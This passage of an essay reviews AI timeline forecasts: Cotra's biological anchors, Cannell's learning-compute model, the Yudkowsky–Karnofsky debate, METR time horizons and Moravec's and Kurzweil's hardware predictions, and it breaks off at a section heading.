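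The medium horizon, for example, has a midpoint on a logarithmic scale of about 3 × 10⁴ seconds, or nearly nine hours. The requirement is then 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP.

| Year | Spending | FLOP per dollar | Gain from algorithms | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 times | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 50 times | 10³¹ |
| 2042 | $360 billion | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ | 320 times | 5 × 10³³ |
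| 2049 | $500 billion | 3 × 10²⁰ | 2,000 times | 3 × 10³⁵ |

The medium horizon gives 2049. Spending reaches its limit in about 2042, after which effective compute grows about 1.8-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold. The same calculation for the middle of the other two ranges gives 2039 for the short horizon and 2061 for the long one.

This simplifies Cotra's method, which used a probability distribution for each requirement and capped how much hardware and algorithms could improve. For each year, her model multiplies the chance that developers can afford enough training under each anchor by that anchor's weight, then adds up the results. The median date was around 2050, or 2053 according to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander notes that keeping only the anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result, because the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out.

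The forecast therefore depends less on the stranger anchors than it might seem, and more on the growth rates and how much computation it takes to run a human-level model. The honeybee comparison tested the assumption about computation.

### What the bee result does to the date

Shor found that an image classifier seemed to do a bee's task with a thousandth of the bee's computation. If the same ratio held for transformative AI, it would need 10¹³ FLOP/s to run instead of 10¹⁶.

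This reduces the training requirement by much more than a factor of 1,000. A network that takes a thousandth of the computation to run also has about a thousandth of the parameters, so it needs about 250 times less data. For the medium horizon, the requirement falls from 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP to about 10³⁰, and the date moves from 2049 to about 2033.

In the full model, the median moves to about 2035. The shift is a little smaller because the change affects some of the anchors less. The evolution anchor, for example, doesn't depend on model size.

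Shor thought the comparison too uncertain to move the forecast that far, and suggested a median of about 2045 instead.

With the corrected ratio of 20 for Shor's classifier, the same calculation gives about 2040, which supports that caution. Shah guessed that a transformative model would need a twentieth of a human brain's computing power. That guess also gives about 2040 with Cotra's tenfold allowance for inefficiency, and about 2036 without it.

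### Cannell's lifetime of learning

In 2022 Cannell proposed a simpler model, in which a system's general ability depends mainly on how much computation it has done while learning. For a brain or an artificial network, this is the number of operations per step multiplied by the number of steps. The model assumes a reasonably efficient design and enough memory for the amount of data.

For animals, Cannell multiplied the number of synapses by 100 steps per second and by the time the animal takes to mature. A honeybee has 10⁹ synapses and takes about 10⁶ seconds, or roughly ten days:

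10⁹ synapses × 100 per second × 10⁶ seconds = 10¹⁷ operations

Few synapses receive close to 100 spikes per second, but Cannell counted the silent connections too, because a GPU would have to process them. For a human brain, this comes to about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or about 10²⁵ FLOP over the 10⁹ seconds to age 30.

Cannell then ranked brains and AI systems together:

| System | Operations during learning | What it can do |
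|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10¹¹ | Behave like a worm |
| DQN, DeepMind's 2013 program | 4 × 10¹⁵ | Play Atari games |
| Honeybee | 10¹⁷ | Forage and navigate |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | Classify images |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ | Hunt and play |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² | Use tools and plan |
| VPT, OpenAI's 2022 agent | 5 × 10²² | Make diamond tools in *Minecraft* |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | Handle many language tasks |
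| Human | 10²⁵ | General intelligence |

Cannell estimated dates by extrapolating the training compute of the largest AI systems, allowing for slower progress in chips. By this projection, AI should have matched the roundworm in the mid-1990s, the honeybee between 2012 and 2016, and the raven between 2016 and 2024. It should match humans between 2026 and 2032. Cannell put the chance of AGI by 2032 at 75%, after allowing for ways the trend might break.

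The human figure is only ten times Cotra's lifetime anchor, to which she gave a weight of 5%. Most of the disagreement about dates comes from how much training a brain-sized network would need. Cotra thought it would probably need far more than a child does, while Cannell thought a child's lifetime was about right.

Cannell argued that Cotra's formula fails when applied to the past, because it would have predicted human-like vision much later than it arrived. A reader who already expected AI sooner than Cotra did was unconvinced and asked to see the calculation.

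The formula does give later dates for animals. Cotra assumed that a model with a person's abilities needs ten times the FLOP/s of a human brain. If the same ratio holds for a bee, whose brain performs 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, training a bee-level model with the medium horizon would take about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At her growth rates, that would be possible shortly before 2025, about ten years later than Cannell's window for the bee. A rat-level model would take about 9 × 10³⁰ FLOP and arrive in 2035. With a short horizon, which may suit a bee better, the bee-level model would need only 5 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the training compute of GPT-3 in 2020.

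Whales are hard to explain with Cannell's model. The long-finned pilot whale has more than twice as many neurons in its cortex as a person, and may have more synapses overall. Cannell replied that these whales mature sooner and have less to learn from in the open ocean, and that people also learn from what earlier generations wrote down. These may be good explanations, but they complicate the model, because the amount of computation alone no longer determines the ranking.

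### Is a *Minecraft* agent as clever as a cat?

The ranking also depends on AI systems being about as capable as the animals near them in the table. Cannell placed VPT somewhere between a cat and a raven. OpenAI trained VPT to imitate people in 70,000 hours of *Minecraft* video, then improved it with rewards.

Cannell at first wrote that VPT played as well as expert humans. Shah, who was helping to organise a *Minecraft* competition for AI, called this "wildly false", because an agent that good should have been able to win the competition's top prize after some fine-tuning. Cannell withdrew the claim and estimated only about a 20% chance that anyone would win the prize that year, which Shah thought reasonable.

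Shah still rated VPT well below a cat, and suspected that it had memorised common human strategies instead of learning to plan. Shah also argued that the real world is much more varied than a game. Cannell answered that many cats see little more than the inside of one house. Cannell also thought that a cat wired into *Minecraft* could probably never learn the long series of steps needed to make a diamond tool, while an agent trained like VPT might do well in a realistic cat simulator.

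Another reader pointed out that a patient trainer can teach a cat to respond to commands and perform tricks, which VPT can't do. Cannell agreed that the cat's brain is more general and learns more efficiently, but doubted that this made the cat more capable in the ways that matter for AGI.

Nobody has built the cat simulator. Even if VPT did well in it, Shah's objection about variety would still apply unless the simulator were as varied as a real cat's world.

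## How have the forecasts fared?

Moravec's predicted dates for hardware were right or too late, and Kurzweil's were too early. Cotra's median of about 2050 for transformative AI now looks much too late, mostly because algorithms improved faster than she assumed. Nobody can yet judge Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI or Cannell's window of 2026 to 2032.

### The hardware dates

| Forecast | Predicted date | What happened |
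|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1988): 10¹³ per second for $10 million | Before 2010 | About 2005, on Grace's price trend |
| Moravec (1988): 10¹³ per second for $1,000 | 2030 | 2020 at the latest |
| Moravec (1998): 10¹⁴ per second on the biggest supercomputers | About 2008 | About 2006 |
| Moravec (1998): 10¹⁴ per second for $1,000 | 2020s | About 2025, on Grace's price trend |
| Kurzweil: 2 × 10¹⁶ per second on a supercomputer | By 2010 | 2012 |
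| Kurzweil: 2 × 10¹⁶ per second for $1,000 | 2020 or 2023 | Not yet; about 2034 if the trend holds |

The table counts each calculation or instruction as one FLOP. It uses each forecaster's own brain estimate, so it doesn't test whether that estimate was right. For example, Moravec could be right about when $1,000 would buy 10¹⁴ operations per second even if a brain needs more than that.

On Kurzweil's curve, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023. An RTX 4090, a gaming card that went on sale in late 2022 for about $1,600, does roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or about 6 × 10¹³ per $1,000. That is about 160 times less than the curve predicted. Most of the gap comes from the hundredfold saving he expected from special circuits. Without that saving, the curve gives 10¹⁴ for 2023, less than twice the card's figure per $1,000.

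### How close is AI to human-level work?

The evaluator METR measures AI progress by time horizon. In March 2025, the best public models had a horizon of about an hour, meaning that they succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled human about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, mostly in software, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

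The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*) reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the task times were consistently wrong by as much as two people's times on the same task usually differ, the horizons would be 2.3 times too long or too short.

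Real work may also be harder than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how AI performs inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal one and 41 times longer than Google's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 amounts to a delay of about a year and a half. That delay is too short to support a forecast of 2050, though Naam also argues that the gap is growing.

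Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, 2027 will see an AI researcher so good that a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI ones. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the forecaster among them with the shortest timelines had given only a 50% chance that such an AI researcher would arrive before 2029. They changed their forecasts mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. Their own model had given less than a 4% chance to the amount of acceleration they infer from that estimate.

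Human-level AI could plausibly arrive in 2029, as Kurzweil forecast, but developers haven't followed the route he described, through brain scans and $1,000 computers. Today's leading models were trained on text and run in data centres. If human-level AI does arrive in 2029, that won't show that his argument about hardware was right.

AI also hasn't gained abilities in the order Moravec predicted. He expected robots in 2026 to have abilities somewhere between a mouse's and a monkey's. Programs can now do software work that takes a skilled person a day, but nobody has shown a single AI system that does everything a rat does. Moravec was forecasting robots, though, and he didn't expect human-level ones until 2040, which is still fourteen years away.

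### What went wrong in Cotra's model

In February 2026, Scott Alexander published a review of Cotra's forecast on Astral Codex Ten, drawing on a 2025 report card by John Crox. Crox had checked researcher Tom Davidson's later version of the model against data from Epoch AI.

According to Alexander, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. His figure combines a 3.6-fold yearly increase in physical compute with a threefold yearly gain from algorithms. Cotra had assumed algorithms would improve by only 30% a year. She and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computing, but they left out the length of training runs, which Epoch AI finds has grown 1.2-fold a year since 2010.

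The expected growth figure of 3.6 looks too high, and Alexander may have confused it with the growth in physical compute. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 multiply to about 2.4-fold growth, and Crox gives about 2.5-fold for Davidson's model. If these lower figures are right, the forecasts missed by even more than Alexander says.

Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, then lowered it. She also had a second-hand summary of an older survey of six fields, in which the computation needed for a task halved every 13 to 36 months. Alexander argues that the error arose because the image study measured progress towards matching the 2012 network AlexNet, which had become an easy task with most of the simple improvements already made. Later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on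 easy ones.

More recent work suggests that even threefold may be too low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts the gain from algorithms at about sixfold a year. According to Epoch AI, the method places many models on a single scale of capability, uses data on their training compute to work out how much of the improvement came from bigger training runs, and attributes the rest to better software.

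The assumed gain from algorithms has a large effect on the date. The table below changes only that gain and keeps Cotra's assumptions about spending and prices. It shows when developers could afford about 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP, the middle of her medium-horizon range.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Basis | Date for the medium horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | Cotra's assumption | 2049 |
| 1.7 times | Hernandez and Brown's rate, unadjusted | 2041 |
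| 3 times | Epoch AI's figure, as Alexander reports it | 2034 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 2030 |

Rounding down the image study's rate therefore made Cotra's forecast about eight years later, and relying on image classifiers at all added at least another seven. The later rows assume that algorithms keep improving at the same speed until the date shown, with no upper limit.

### Does faster growth bring Davidson's date to 2030?

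Davidson's 2023 model adds a feedback loop to Cotra's, in which AI speeds up AI research as it becomes able to do more of the work. Alexander reports that this moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. Crox's update started from a slightly earlier date, around 2040, for AI able to do all of the economy's tasks.

Alexander writes that putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model gives 2030. But Crox made two changes, and faster growth alone moved the date only to late 2034.

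Crox's second change was to cut the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, assuming 2022 algorithms. Davidson's 10³⁶ was in line with Cotra's anchors, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that Epoch AI's later GATE model took its requirement from the same method. Crox guessed that the AI systems of 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI researchers' tasks, and used Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase in effective compute. His lower figure is therefore not based on brains.

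With both changes, the model gave a date of late 2028. The 2030 figure is an average that includes slower and faster scenarios, which ranged from 2026 to 2035. In the fastest scenario, AI could do every task by the end of 2026. That forecast has almost certainly failed, since less than a month of the year remains.

Correcting the growth rate removes most of Cotra's error, but Crox arrived at 2030 only by replacing the biological anchor with a guess about what existing AI could do.

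### Cotra's own revision

In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Cotra moved her median forecast to 2040. She attributed the change mostly to "thinking about things more and talking about them with people", not to events. Alexander guesses that her median has become earlier since.

One commenter on Astral Codex Ten found this suspicious, arguing that if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress in 2020, social pressure might have led her to adjust something else until the answer sounded reasonable again. The reply was that the image study was the only usable one at the time, so she had little freedom to choose a different rate. The commenter pointed out that Cotra made about five changes in 2022, none of which simply raised that rate. Evidently, other defensible changes could also give an earlier date. Social pressure could therefore have influenced her choices, but this isn't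 evidence that it did, and her openness about how little time she had spent on algorithms counts somewhat against it.

### Real training runs against the anchors

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used under 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. The forum user backslashN adds in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the initial training on text. Vladimir Nesov cautioned in a reply that Anthropic's strongest models could have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

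Cotra's forecast of physical compute was about right, or slightly too high. Her assumptions about spending and prices imply about 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest training run of 2026. At her price, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $190 million. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on all its computing, including experiments and running models for customers, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

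Cotra stated most of her anchors in terms of 2020 algorithms, so they should be compared with effective compute, which includes algorithmic gains since then, rather than with the raw 10²⁶ FLOP. Over six years, a threefold gain each year multiplies compute by about 700, and a sixfold gain each year multiplies it by nearly 50,000.

| | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Cotra's lifetime anchor | 10²⁴ |
| Cannell's figure for a human | 10²⁵ |
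| Most Claude models of 2026, as trained | Under 10²⁶ |
| The same, with threefold yearly gains since 2020 | Under 7 × 10²⁸ |
| The same, with sixfold yearly gains since 2020 | Under 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Cotra's short horizon | 10³¹–10³⁴ |
| Cotra's genome anchor | 10³³ |
| Cotra's medium horizon | 10³⁴–10³⁷ |
| Cotra's long horizon | 10³⁷–10⁴⁰ |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ |

In raw FLOP, a 10²⁶ training run falls short of the bottom of the short-horizon range by a factor of 100,000. After the adjustment, it falls short by a factor of between 2 and 140.

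The comparison is strong evidence against the lifetime anchor as it stands. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took 2 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is at least 20 times the anchor, yet GPT-4 was not transformative. Current methods evidently need more computation than a brain performs while growing up, or something besides computation. Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 5%, so its failure has little effect on her overall forecast.

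Nobody can test the higher anchors this way until transformative AI exists. If a 10²⁷ FLOP training run produced it in 2027, the adjusted total would be between 2 × 10³⁰ and 3 × 10³² FLOP, around the lower half of the short-horizon range. Cotra put most of her weight on larger requirements. If progress stalled instead, the same training runs would be consistent with any of the higher anchors.

The adjustment is shaky because it assumes that better algorithms multiply every FLOP by the same amount. Some algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in one of 10²⁵. The gain since 2020 then depends on the size of the run used to measure it. A 2026 model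 may also do things that no amount of computation would have achieved with 2020 methods, and for those the adjusted figure has no clear meaning.

Alexander tests the anchors by comparing Cotra's horizons with METR's. AI can already do most tasks that take a person seconds, but it isn't transformative, so he rules out the shortest horizon. He also doubts that AI will need a horizon of years, because people can usually divide long projects into shorter ones. Forecasters he cites guessed that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own development.

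But METR's horizon measures what a finished model can do, while Cotra's measures the delay before a model gets feedback in training. A model trained mostly to predict the next word, with almost immediate feedback, can still learn to do a day's work. The progress METR has measured therefore doesn't rule out the short-horizon anchor. That progress could even support the anchor, because models have become able to do long tasks with far less computation than the longer horizons would require.

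### Cannell's milestones

Judged on computation alone, Cannell's dates for AI to match each animal were either right or too late. AlexNet passed his honeybee figure of 10¹⁷ operations in 2012, at the start of his 2012 to 2016 window. GPT-3 passed his raven figure of 2 × 10²² in 2020, in the middle of his window for the raven. GPT-4 passed his human figure of 10²⁵ in 2023, three years before his window for humans opened.

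This early arrival is awkward for him, because GPT-4 was not AGI. His theory allows for inefficient designs, and ten times more computation could easily compensate for the inefficiency. But in 2026 several frontier models were still within that factor of ten, and Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Two systems trained with the same number of FLOP in different years can have very different abilities, so training compute alone is a poor guide to ability.

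Whether AI has reached the ability of a honeybee or a raven depends on the task, and nobody has tested AI on most of what either animal does. Cannell's 75% chance of AGI by 2032 looks much better today than Cotra's median of 2050, but he published his forecast two years after hers and had seen GPT-3 and its early successors.

### One bad parameter, or a bad method?

Alexander thinks the structure of Cotra's forecast was sound. AI improved smoothly as effective compute grew, and developers built the huge data centres that her spending forecast implied. He blames the wrong result mainly on a single parameter, along with a few smaller errors that all happened to push the date later.

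He does fault the way she handled uncertainty. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised it for using fixed values for algorithmic progress and the price of computing instead of a range for each. A range for algorithmic progress would have widened the forecast and shown how much it depended on that estimate. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist had also noticed that the estimate was based on a single paper about image classifiers, but mentioned this almost in passing while arguing about hardware.

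A critic on the forum LessWrong replied that the method itself was at fault, as the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued at the time. Multiplying rough guesses works when each guess is fairly close. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two in random directions, their product is typically off by a factor of about five. But the method fails if one of the guesses has no connection to what is being estimated. The critic's example is the evolution anchor, which consists almost entirely of computation by nematodes that had no bearing on how humans evolved. Averaging can reduce the noise in reasonable estimates, but the critic thought that here it hid a flaw in how the estimates were produced.

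Alexander answers that removing the strange anchors barely changes the date. The critic compares this to an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth and includes a 10% chance of the return of Christ and another 10% chance of aliens sharing their technology. The extremes cancel out, but you would wonder about the rest of the forecast.

Alexander and the critic also disagree about whether AI progress has been as continuous as Cotra assumed. Around 2024 developers began training models to reason at length before answering, which improved results without a larger initial training run. Epoch AI found that its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the following two years as in the two before. The critic considers this the kind of new method that Cotra's approach couldn't predict. Alexander thinks the change was too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. The calculation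 that updates only the rate of algorithmic progress supports his view of its size, since the faster rate moves the medium horizon to the early 2030s without any separate allowance for reasoning models. But the newer estimates of algorithmic progress may already include part of the gain from those models.

David Schneider-Joseph, a reader whom Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, found a more specific problem. According to Schneider-Joseph, Cotra estimated that AI algorithms were about 2.5 orders of magnitude (roughly 300 times) less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She reached this figure by comparing human inventions with their counterparts in nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons have almost nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, so someone using them in 2000 or 2040 would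 have got nearly the same answer. Cotra's central estimate of running compute allows only a factor of ten for the gap, but the objection applies to that number too.

Alexander found the point interesting and asked whether everyone had missed it. It also weakens his own defence of the model. Cotra treated the gap as a fact about 2020 and counted algorithmic progress from that year. If the same comparisons would have given the same gap in 2000, a forecaster could just as easily have counted from then and included twenty more years of progress. Those years would reduce the training requirement by a factor of about 190 at Cotra's rate of 30% a year, or by a factor of 3.5 billion at the threefold annual rate that Alexander considers correct.

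## Is matching a brain's computing power a milestone for general intelligence?

The argument that matching the brain's computing power is a milestone has three premises. First, the human brain shows that a certain amount of computing power is enough for general intelligence. Second, evolution put that much computing power to good use without foresight, so engineers, or the training processes they run, should be able to do so too. Third, animals with more computing power are generally more intelligent, so AI should gain abilities roughly in step with hardware. If all three are right, AGI should arrive soon after computers match the human brain's computing power.

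Supercomputers matched the human brain's computing power around 2011, on the central estimate, and fifteen years later there is still no AGI. The premise about the brain is the safest of the three, although the true figure may be higher than the central estimate. Most of the dispute is about how quickly people can find a program that uses the computing power well, and whether intelligence lies on a single scale.

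### A budget without a recipe

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues through imaginary conversations with forecasters that the brain's computing power is almost no help in predicting when AGI will arrive. He says the date depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Only the available computing has a usable graph. Knowledge tends to accumulate, so the computing requirement keeps falling until it meets the rising supply. That is a reason to expect AGI eventually, but nobody knows how much computing AGI would take with today's knowledge, and the brain's computing power isn't the requirement at any level of knowledge.

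One of his examples is the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. The winning entry in 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 separate models. At the time, there was no standard way to turn a lot of extra computing into better results. Wider neural networks helped little and deeper ones mostly failed to train, so training one much larger model was not a promising alternative.

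Any forecast that treats better algorithms as a reduction in the computing a task needs runs into a problem when it is applied to the past. Cotra assumed that the computing needed for a task halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky applied this assumption backwards and found it implied that researchers in 2006 could have matched any AI system of 2021 with about fifty times as much computing. He thought this was absurd, because the techniques of 2006 couldn't have used the extra computing. Assuming faster algorithmic progress makes the multiplier larger but doesn't solve the problem.

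Yudkowsky is also confident that a mind as capable as a person's could run on less computing power than the brain uses. A neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person does in half a second can involve only about a hundred steps in sequence. The brain makes up for this by doing a huge number of operations at once. A fast processor can do a thousand parallel operations one after another, but a thousand slow processors can't always divide up a sequence of a thousand operations, because each operation may need the result of the one before. A computer should therefore need much less computing power than the brain for some tasks.

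That argument seems sound for some tasks, though it doesn't show how much of human thinking they make up. His other argument is weaker. He estimates that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum for its computation, and takes this as a sign that biology is inefficient in general. But a brain could waste energy on every operation and still need very few operations. *Foom & Doom 1* describes the extreme version of this view, once common among people worried about AI, in which a small team builds a superintelligence, a "brain in a box in a basement", with very little computing power.

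### Why not count watts?

Yudkowsky says that comparing the FLOP/s of computers and brains is no better a way to predict when AGI will arrive than comparing their power consumption. Nobody concludes that AGI should have arrived when engineers learned to supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts. Brains and computers obviously use energy differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing FLOP/s only sounds reasonable because we know so little about how either would produce general intelligence.

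In a similar example from Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, a Victorian scientist wants to know when people will travel through space and notices that the moon already does. Ships have been getting bigger for centuries, so the scientist forecasts space travel for the year when a ship will be as big as the moon.

Karnofsky, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, answers that he would be interested in a forecast based on watts if the evidence for it looked like the evidence for computation. AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power, show insect-like abilities at roughly insect-like power, and begin to see and recognise speech as its power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. There would also have to be no better measure, whereas in reality extra power is used mainly to do more computation.

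This also answers the moon example well, because neural networks improve with more computation, whereas a ship doesn't travel better through space as it approaches the moon's size. The part about insects is less certain, because the honeybee comparison could favour either the bee or the network depending on the assumptions. Karnofsky's reply also doesn't show that the *brain's* figure is the right milestone, because computation can matter a great deal even if the amount an animal uses isn't special.

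### Does cheap computing produce the ideas?

Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, thought the essay understated the importance of hardware. Computing has grown by many factors of ten over the history of AI, while human work on AI has grown by only a few. More computing improves systems directly and lets researchers run more experiments and discover methods that would have been useless on smaller machines. He therefore thought forecasters should track knowledge and labour but focus most on computing, because it changes the most.

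Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, asked how this could be right when some old methods seem hopeless at any scale. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed simple scripts, wouldn't perform like GPT-3 on a bigger computer. Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested that every algorithm has a range within which extra computing power helps, and that new algorithms mostly extend the range. In Xu's view, researchers find these algorithms soon after the hardware makes them worth finding, so hardware still determines how fast AI progresses. Kosoy doubted that the relationship between computing power and performance would stay smooth as one kind of algorithm replaced another.

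Paul Christiano compared the chess program Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, with a much newer program. With the newer software alone, a team could have won that championship for about a fiftieth of the winner's computing costs. With newer hardware and the old software, it could have won for far less than a thousandth. Hardware therefore looks more important for matching the best program of 1995, but software looks far more important for matching the best program of 2015, because the old program couldn't reach that standard with any realistic amount of computing.

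AGI is more like the second case, because nobody has yet built a system that meets the standard. Chess supports Yudkowsky's claim that computing can't replace missing ideas. It doesn't refute Shulman's claim that computing helps people find those ideas, because a test of finished programs can't measure that. Kaplan's statement that algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in AI's abilities also leaves open whether computing helps people find ideas, because developers now discover algorithms by running many experiments that use a lot of computing power.

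The AI researcher Rich Sutton argued that methods which exploit growing computing power eventually outperform the alternatives. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replies in *A Better Lesson* that all of AI's successes so far have needed a lot of human ingenuity, and that a method which saves ingenuity in one place often requires it in another. If Brooks is right, a forecast needs some estimate of how long people will take to find the necessary ideas, which can't be derived from a brain's FLOP/s.

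### A bound instead of a date

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticisms of Cotra's forecast. He doubts that anyone will build transformative AI through one huge trial-and-error training run. He also thinks a lack of suitable training data could hold AI back, and that a new idea from neuroscience could make the huge training runs unnecessary. But the forecast describes one route that might work, and by the time developers can afford it, someone will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one.

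He turned this into probabilities by asking how surprised he would be if transformative AI hadn't arrived by a given year. Being "mildly surprised" would normally mean a probability of 60 to 65%, but he lowered it to 50% for 2060 because he thought such a dramatic claim carried a burden of proof.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10–50% |
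| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33–90% |

The argument supports the low ends of these ranges much better than the high ends. If a known route will be affordable by 2060, it would be odd to give AI almost no chance of arriving by then. But knowing the cost of an expensive route doesn't help predict how soon somebody will find a cheap one. Karnofsky rejected any probability above 50% by 2036 on separate grounds, because he judged that too many uncertain things would have to go right. That limit now looks too low, since some forecasters in 2026 give even odds that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

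Yudkowsky rejected even the bound, because it assumes the compute-heavy route would work. He suspected that GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level". Karnofsky thought something fairly close to that design was a strong contender. Nobody has tested Yudkowsky's exact claim, since developers have added reasoning and a lot of reinforcement learning to the original design. But the leading systems of 2026 are recognisably derived from GPT-3 and far more capable, which is closer to what Karnofsky expected.

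Yudkowsky's position also had a tension, which he let the imaginary Open Philanthropy point out. If the brain-based estimate can't even set a limit on how much computing AGI needs, it is hard to say that the estimate is predictably too high. He accepted that there was "some justice" in this. He then separated his claim that the method tells us very little from his expectation, on other grounds, that AGI would arrive well before 2050. That expectation has held up well, but this isn't evidence that the method tells us very little.

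Yudkowsky also pointed out that Cotra's median was thirty years away, and that the writer Charles Platt had said long ago that AI forecasts always give that number. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts don't fit this rule closely, and that "a few decades" was a reasonable answer for most of the period in which they were made. Christiano asked what other method had done better. Yudkowsky's essay doesn't offer one, since his advice is to expect little or no warning.

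### Why is there no artificial bee?

Yudkowsky wrote that if computing power were enough, supercomputers should have been much better at matching a spider's vision and agility. Supercomputers passed the estimates for a honeybee brain's computing power in 1989 and a rat brain's in 1999, but there is still no machine with either animal's full set of skills.

Supercomputers in 1989 didn't produce insect-level intelligence, partly because almost nobody tried. The machines cost millions of dollars, and their owners had more valuable uses for them. Researchers also need more computing power than it takes to run one finished brain, because they have to try many designs that fail. The writer gwern made this point about Moravec's forecast in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Serious research can start only once the hardware is cheap, and deep learning didn't take off immediately even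 then.

A rough calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that finding a good design takes 1,000 attempts a year, and that each attempt has to learn for as long as the animal takes to mature. The computing needed, as a multiple of the brain's own, is then:

1,000 attempts × seconds to mature ÷ 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year

| | Honeybee | Rat | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to mature | 10⁶ seconds (about 12 days) | 5 × 10⁶ seconds (about 2 months) | 10⁹ seconds (about 30 years) |
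| Multiple of the brain's computing | 32 | 160 | 32,000 |
| Computing needed (FLOP/s) | 4 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Fastest supercomputer, on the trend | 1995 | 2008 | 2030 |
| Single chip, on the trend | 2007 | 2020 | Far in the future |

The 1,000 figure is arbitrary, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. The delay is much longer for people than for bees because people take so long to grow up. An ordinary laboratory with one top chip could have done this kind of research at the scale of a rat brain only since about 2020, so the absence of an artificial rat is weaker evidence against the parity argument than the 1999 date suggests. AI clusters are ahead of the supercomputer trend, and the Colossus cluster already has enough raw speed for such experiments at the scale of a human brain, so a shortage of computing is becoming a weak explanation for the absence of human-level AI too.

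The failure to match a honeybee is harder to explain, because by this calculation laboratories have had enough computing power for about two decades. One remaining explanation is that a robot bee would have to carry its own computer. Cannell points out that the small GPUs a typical robot can carry and cool read at most a few hundred gigabytes of memory per second, which he considers roughly a honeybee's level. So the hardware on board a robot has only just caught up with the bee, long after data centres passed it. Building a body that can fly, land and gather nectar is a separate problem, which more computing power does not solve.

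One forum commenter guessed that researchers in 2008 could probably have got a small GPT model working within a year on the hardware of the time if they had been given the full recipe. The commenter thought that with today's computers but no recipe, they would still have needed many years to reach GPT-3, because thinking up experiments and interpreting the results takes longer than running them. If this is roughly right, lack of knowledge limited progress in 2008 more than lack of computing power did.

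### Birds and aircraft

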